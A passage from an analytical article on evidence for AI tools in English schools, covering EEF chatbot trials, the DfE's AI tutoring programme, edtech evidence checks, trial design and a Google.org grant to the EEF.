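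The finding would probably lose detail on the way to pupils. The report would describe a small loss after one revision session, in schools that had volunteered. The guidance might shorten this to "use guided mode", and pupils might hear only that their school allows AI for revision. Teachers who know the research can correct these simplifications. The EEF funds a network of 32 Research Schools across England and plans to spread its guidance on AI through them.

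### What schools buy

Schools in England mostly choose their own software, often with little information beyond what the company tells them. The DfE paid the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body for teachers, to pilot an evidence board that would check companies' claims. The College's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) describes the pilot, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. A few companies submitted portfolios of evidence, which trained reviewers judged against set criteria.

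Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* that the pilot found the evidence was often "fragmented" and insufficient, and most of the companies' claims were "impossible to substantiate". A product with poor evidence may still work. But companies that agree to an inspection probably have better evidence than those that don't, so the evidence for the rest of the market may be worse.

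Schools can also question companies before buying a product. The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Check* (2026) gives schools questions about their own needs, the product's features and the research behind it. The EEF's trials suggest also asking whether pupils took the test without using the product and what the control group used.

The EdTech Testbed is meant to produce better answers. In January 2026 the government put the cost of expanding it at £23 million, slightly below the £24 million Leaton Gray gives for the programme. The first stage is up to 100 quick evaluations in schools and colleges, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base*. The DfE commissions another organisation to run these, and the EEF advises on methods. The EEF then pays for full trials of the most promising products. With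 100 quick evaluations, some products will look good by luck, and the full trials should show which ones.

An earlier DfE scheme shows why comparison groups matter. The department spent £850,000 helping schools use technology, but evaluators of the scheme's second year could not tell whether schools had improved because of the help or because all schools were becoming more confident with technology. Whittaker reported in *DfE can’t say whether £850k edtech scheme improved schools* that there was "no statistical difference" between schools that got help and schools that didn't in four of the five areas the evaluation covered.

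### The government's AI tutors

Ministers promised in the Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (2026) that schools would have AI tutors by the end of 2027, and they are not waiting for the EEF's results. The table compares their plan with the EEF's.

| Date | AI tutoring programme | EEF trials |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | DfE announces the programme | |
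| April to June 2026 | Government invites bids and chooses suppliers | EEF opens its fund in June |
| Second half of 2026 | Suppliers develop and test tools with schools | EEF chooses three teams |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Tools may start to reach schools | Researchers work in schools |
| End of 2027 | Tools due in schools | First findings due by now |

If the trials take as long to report as the EEF's earlier AI trials did, some results will arrive in 2028, after the tutors.

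The suppliers are to build tools for Years 9 and 10 in English, maths, science and modern languages, according to the government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026). Each gets £300,000. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported that six UK companies had won places in June, but Kenney's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (2026) put the full number at eight. Google was one of the eight but has since been replaced by the consultancy PA Consulting. The eight awards total £2.4 million, nearly as much as the EEF's whole fund.

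The figure of 450,000 pupils a year is the most that the tools could reach among pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, not a forecast of how many will use them. The suppliers are working only on Years 9 and 10. If the three year groups are about the same size, the maximum for those two is 300,000.

The programme's other prominent figure is that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months. Chantler-Hicks (2026) pointed out in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that this figure comes from EEF research on tutoring by adults. Becky Francis told her that tutoring was one of the best-evidenced ways to help pupils who need extra support, but that "the evidence on AI provision is in its infancy". Francis thought AI models had potential, but wanted schools to monitor any AI tutors carefully and keep them closely aligned with classroom teaching.

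An adult tutor can notice when a pupil has stopped trying, and the pupil may work harder to avoid letting the tutor down. Tutors asked the government to consult them before introducing AI tools because they feared a lack of human oversight, according to *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026). The government says teachers will supervise the testing, but it is less clear how much supervision there will be once the tools are in ordinary use.

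David Monis-Weston, who works on education technology at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, raised a related worry at a July hearing recorded in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026). Schools in poor areas often struggle to recruit specialist teachers, and he feared that officials might give their pupils an AI tutor instead. He also said that many promising early studies had counted only the children who used the tool properly, who tended to be those with resilience and support.

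At the end of the pilot, the suppliers will report on their tools' impact on pupils and teachers. The government promises robust testing but has not named an independent evaluator in its announcements. Since the evidence board found most companies' claims impossible to substantiate, the government should not choose tools for national use on the basis of the suppliers' own reports. The suppliers will own the intellectual property in their prototypes, according to *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), a notice on Find Tender, the government's procurement site. The DfE plans to share what it learns from the research with other companies.

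#### What the EEF's trials can tell the programme

The EEF's fund excludes purpose-built tutors, so none of its three trials will show whether any of the government's tools works. A tutor that follows the national curriculum and reports each pupil's mistakes to the teacher might work better than Gemini, or it might work less well, for example because pupils find it dull and stop using it.

The trials can still inform how schools use the tutors. If Year 9 pupils rarely use Guided Learning at home, the DfE should be wary of a plan that relies on homework. If pupils on free school meals gain less because they have no device to use it on, the programme may need to pay for laptops as well as software. Josh Hillman of the Nuffield Foundation told the House of Commons Education Committee that around 45% of families with children lack the devices, internet connection or digital skills they need.

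The maths trial will also give the programme a benchmark. If Guided Learning raised scores by 0.15 SD and a government-funded tutor raised them by 0.17 SD, the tutor would improve on usual homework but add only 0.02 SD to what pupils could get from a chatbot many schools already have. Two separate trials with different pupils and tests couldn't reliably measure such a small difference. The DfE would need to test its tutors directly against a guided chatbot before concluding that they were worth paying for.

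### Safety standards and benchmarks

Every tool in the tutoring programme must meet the DfE's safety standards, including the rule against giving full solutions by default. BIT's comparison of guided and standard modes will be the fund's most direct test of this rule. If pupils did just as well in standard mode, the DfE would have reason to review the rule, but one revision session in one subject would not justify dropping it.

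The government is also developing national benchmarks that test the AI itself. Hundreds of teachers are helping to write example classroom conversations and criteria for scoring the AI's replies, so that officials can quickly check whether a new model is accurate, safe and suitable for the pupils' age. In a separate project, the DfE has given a consultancy £300,000 to write standards for how teachers use AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026).

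Some of the conversations will be hard to score. John Roberts, who is responsible for the tutoring programme and is interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, gave MPs the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which schools teach almost everywhere and which ends with two young people killing themselves. A chatbot has to discuss that ending for homework and also recognise when a pupil is no longer talking about the play.

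A benchmark scores what an AI writes, not what pupils learn. An AI tutor could ask excellent questions in every test conversation and still teach very little if real pupils keep typing "idk" until it stops asking.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

By contrast, in September 2026 New York City, the largest school district in the United States, banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all pupils, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Miami-Dade, another large district, has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high school pupils. Accelerate, an American non-profit, contrasts these decisions in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) and points out that there is hardly any research on which tools improve results. It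 has commissioned studies of AI products with about 21,000 pupils in 14 states and is still publishing the findings.

Some evidence existed when the districts acted. For their November update, Fesler and colleagues found five good studies of pupils in American schools, all released by June. But at least three of the five tested products made for schools, so those studies are little help in deciding whether a 12-year-old should have ChatGPT in class. Fesler and colleagues also warn against applying the update's findings broadly to American schools.

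There is a good case for restricting AI early, because a district can lift a ban much more easily than it can help a child who has gone through three years of school without learning to write an argument. The Turkish experiment gives some reason to expect harm when pupils can simply ask AI for answers, and younger children are probably less able to resist doing so.

But a school ban doesn't stop pupils using AI at home, where no teacher can see what they ask for. It may also take help away from the pupils who have the least. Monis-Weston told the House of Commons Education Committee that children have always asked parents and friends for help, sometimes to copy and sometimes to get going again, but that some have nobody to ask. New York's ban seems easier to defend than Los Angeles's, because older teenagers are closer to exams and jobs and have more knowledge to check AI's answers against.

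England's ministers want to act early by giving pupils more AI. Their best argument is how far disadvantaged pupils already trail others. In 2024–25, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5 in both English and maths GCSE, against 52.8% of other pupils, according to Chantler-Hicks. A pupil who was in Year 9 when the DfE announced its AI tutors will take GCSEs in summer 2028, and a full trial of the finished tools would probably report too late to help that pupil.

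Waiting has advantages too. New software takes up teachers' time as well as schools' money. Monis-Weston calculated that a teacher who loses three minutes of an hour-long lesson to faulty technology loses 5% of teaching time. And once every school has an AI tutor, researchers have no control group left for testing whether it works.

The DfE could act and learn at the same time by choosing at random which schools get the tutors first. Suppose 200 schools sign up, 100 start in autumn 2027 and the others start a year later. With 50 pupils tested in each school, and the same assumptions as for the EEF's trials, the smallest detectable effect would be

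2.8 × √(4 × 0.5 × [0.15/200 + 0.85/10,000]) = 0.11 SD.

For disadvantaged pupils alone, it would be about 0.13 standard deviations. No school would wait more than a year, and many would have had to wait anyway if the DfE couldn't train everyone at once.

### Do trials ask the right questions about disadvantage?

Sandra Leaton Gray's criticism goes beyond the tutoring programme. Trials can show whether something improves a chosen outcome, but she argues that the choice of outcome is never neutral. If test scores become the main measure of value, researchers and schools may pay less attention to childhood, relationships and inequality. She thinks the EEF's success has narrowed people's idea of what education research should investigate. She also argues that 15 years of evidence about what works has not solved the problem of disadvantage it was supposed to address.

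Ben Williamson similarly complains that the government's AI policy moves from prototypes to pilots to a national standard without anyone asking whether the public wants AI tutors. Downes (2026), in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, summarises his argument that AI may be a contested technology that calls for wider democratic debate. A trial can't settle that debate, because parents might reasonably prefer a human teacher even if a chatbot raised their child's marks by slightly more.

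Neil Selwyn, a professor at Monash University in Australia, told MPs that it was almost impossible to show that technology causes learning, because every classroom is different and so much changes at once. This is too pessimistic, because random assignment is designed to deal with that problem. He also doubts that a result from one setting will hold across a whole country, which is a stronger objection.

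The persistence of the attainment gap is also weak evidence against trials, because family income, housing and school budgets all affect the gap, and no trial of a reading programme changes them. The gap might have been wider without the evidence from trials, or schools might have ignored that evidence. Trials are relevant to inequality because they are one of the best ways to find out whether a popular product helps richer pupils more. Yet of 56 research reviews on classroom technology, almost none examined differences by socio-economic background, according to Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown*.

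The EEF's best reply may be its Core Components Project, which Rose Lea and Ellie Brown of the EEF described in October 2026. A trial usually tests a whole package, such as new lessons, training and worksheets, so nobody knows which part made the difference. The EEF has therefore listed 78 components in 12 groups and recorded which of them appear in more than 180 programmes it has evaluated. One component is telling pupils how they are doing during a task, which includes a teacher commenting on pupils' writing as they work, a teaching assistant correcting a child who is reading aloud, and a maths program marking each answer immediately.

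This lets researchers study practices as well as products, which answers part of Leaton Gray's objection. But Lea and Brown acknowledge that the list alone doesn't show which components work. Suppose programmes with immediate feedback gain an average of 0.12 SD and the others gain 0.05 SD. If most of the feedback programmes also involve one-to-one tutoring, the tutoring might explain the whole difference. Like a survey, the comparison can't rule this out, because nobody assigned the components at random.

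It also does not resolve Leaton Gray's concern about children's development, because that would take a study that followed children for years. The EEF could pay for one, and its trials could help researchers decide which kinds of thinking to track.

### Products that change faster than trials report

Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London who has studied AI in education for over 30 years, told the House of Commons Education Committee that researchers need new ways to produce robust evidence about technologies that change so quickly. Monis-Weston told MPs that a year and a half earlier he could have said confidently that language models were bad at maths, but that by July 2026 the latest ones were exceptionally good at it. The problem also affects ordinary school software. Accelerate cites the American reviewer EdReports, which found that evidence for an established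 product rarely applies to AI features the company adds later.

Some findings will stay useful after the products tested have been replaced. Monis-Weston said that research on calculators had found a sensitive period around Years 4 and 5, when children are learning arithmetic and a calculator lets them avoid the practice they need. Before and after that, he said, it does little harm. If he is right, a new model of calculator doesn't change the finding, because it is about how children learn. An equivalent finding for chatbots might be that pupils should attempt a new kind of problem alone before asking for help, but can safely get help sooner with a kind they have already mastered.

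Repeating a result with a different product also helps. The Education Endowment Foundation found the same pattern of time saved and falling use with ChatGPT in secondary schools and Aila in primary schools, so the pattern doesn't depend on one product or one kind of school. BIT could provide a similar check if its trial includes enough pupils using Copilot and enough using Gemini.

Officials could then use the government's benchmarks to check whether a result still applies after a chatbot is updated. Suppose the trials show that pupils learn more when a chatbot requires them to attempt a question before it gives the answer. After each update, officials could run a set of test conversations to see how often it still does this. If the figure fell only from 95% to 94% of conversations, schools could go on relying on the result. If it fell to 60%, they should stop until someone had tested the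 new version with pupils. These checks would be much cheaper than running a trial for every update, but they work only if the researchers have correctly identified why pupils learned more.

The pupils will change too. Those in the 2027 trials were near the end of primary school when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Children who have had chatbots since they were learning to read may respond differently, and no benchmark would detect the difference.

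### The Google.org grant

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has given the EEF $2.4 million (£1.8 million) for a three-year project to create an interactive, open-source tool that will advise teachers and school leaders on how best to use technology and AI. The tool will draw on trials from around the world, and the EEF will use generative AI to make the research easier to find and understand. The grant averages £600,000 a year, equivalent to a little over 4% of the £13.7 million a year from the EEF's latest government grant. At the same time, the EEF is paying for a trial of Google's Guided Learning.

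Nothing published suggests that the grant influenced the choice of Gemini or will influence the results. According to the EEF's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the foundation invited bids from any qualified team, and Verian will run the maths trial. Other researchers will review Verian's study plan, which the EEF will publish. The EEF also has two trials that involve Microsoft's Copilot, a rival to Google's Gemini.

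These safeguards apply to any EEF trial. The EEF's announcement of the grant does not describe any specific to Google, such as a rule barring staff who manage the grant from decisions about the Gemini trial. It also doesn't say whether Google.org can comment on the tool's advice before teachers see it. The EEF has also not said who proposed Guided Learning for the maths trial, or whether Google will provide free accounts or technical help.

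The EEF may be in an awkward position if Guided Learning does badly in the trial, because it will have to report this to teachers, perhaps through a tool that Google.org paid for. It could prevent much of the suspicion about Google's influence by publishing the grant's terms on editorial control before Verian has any results.
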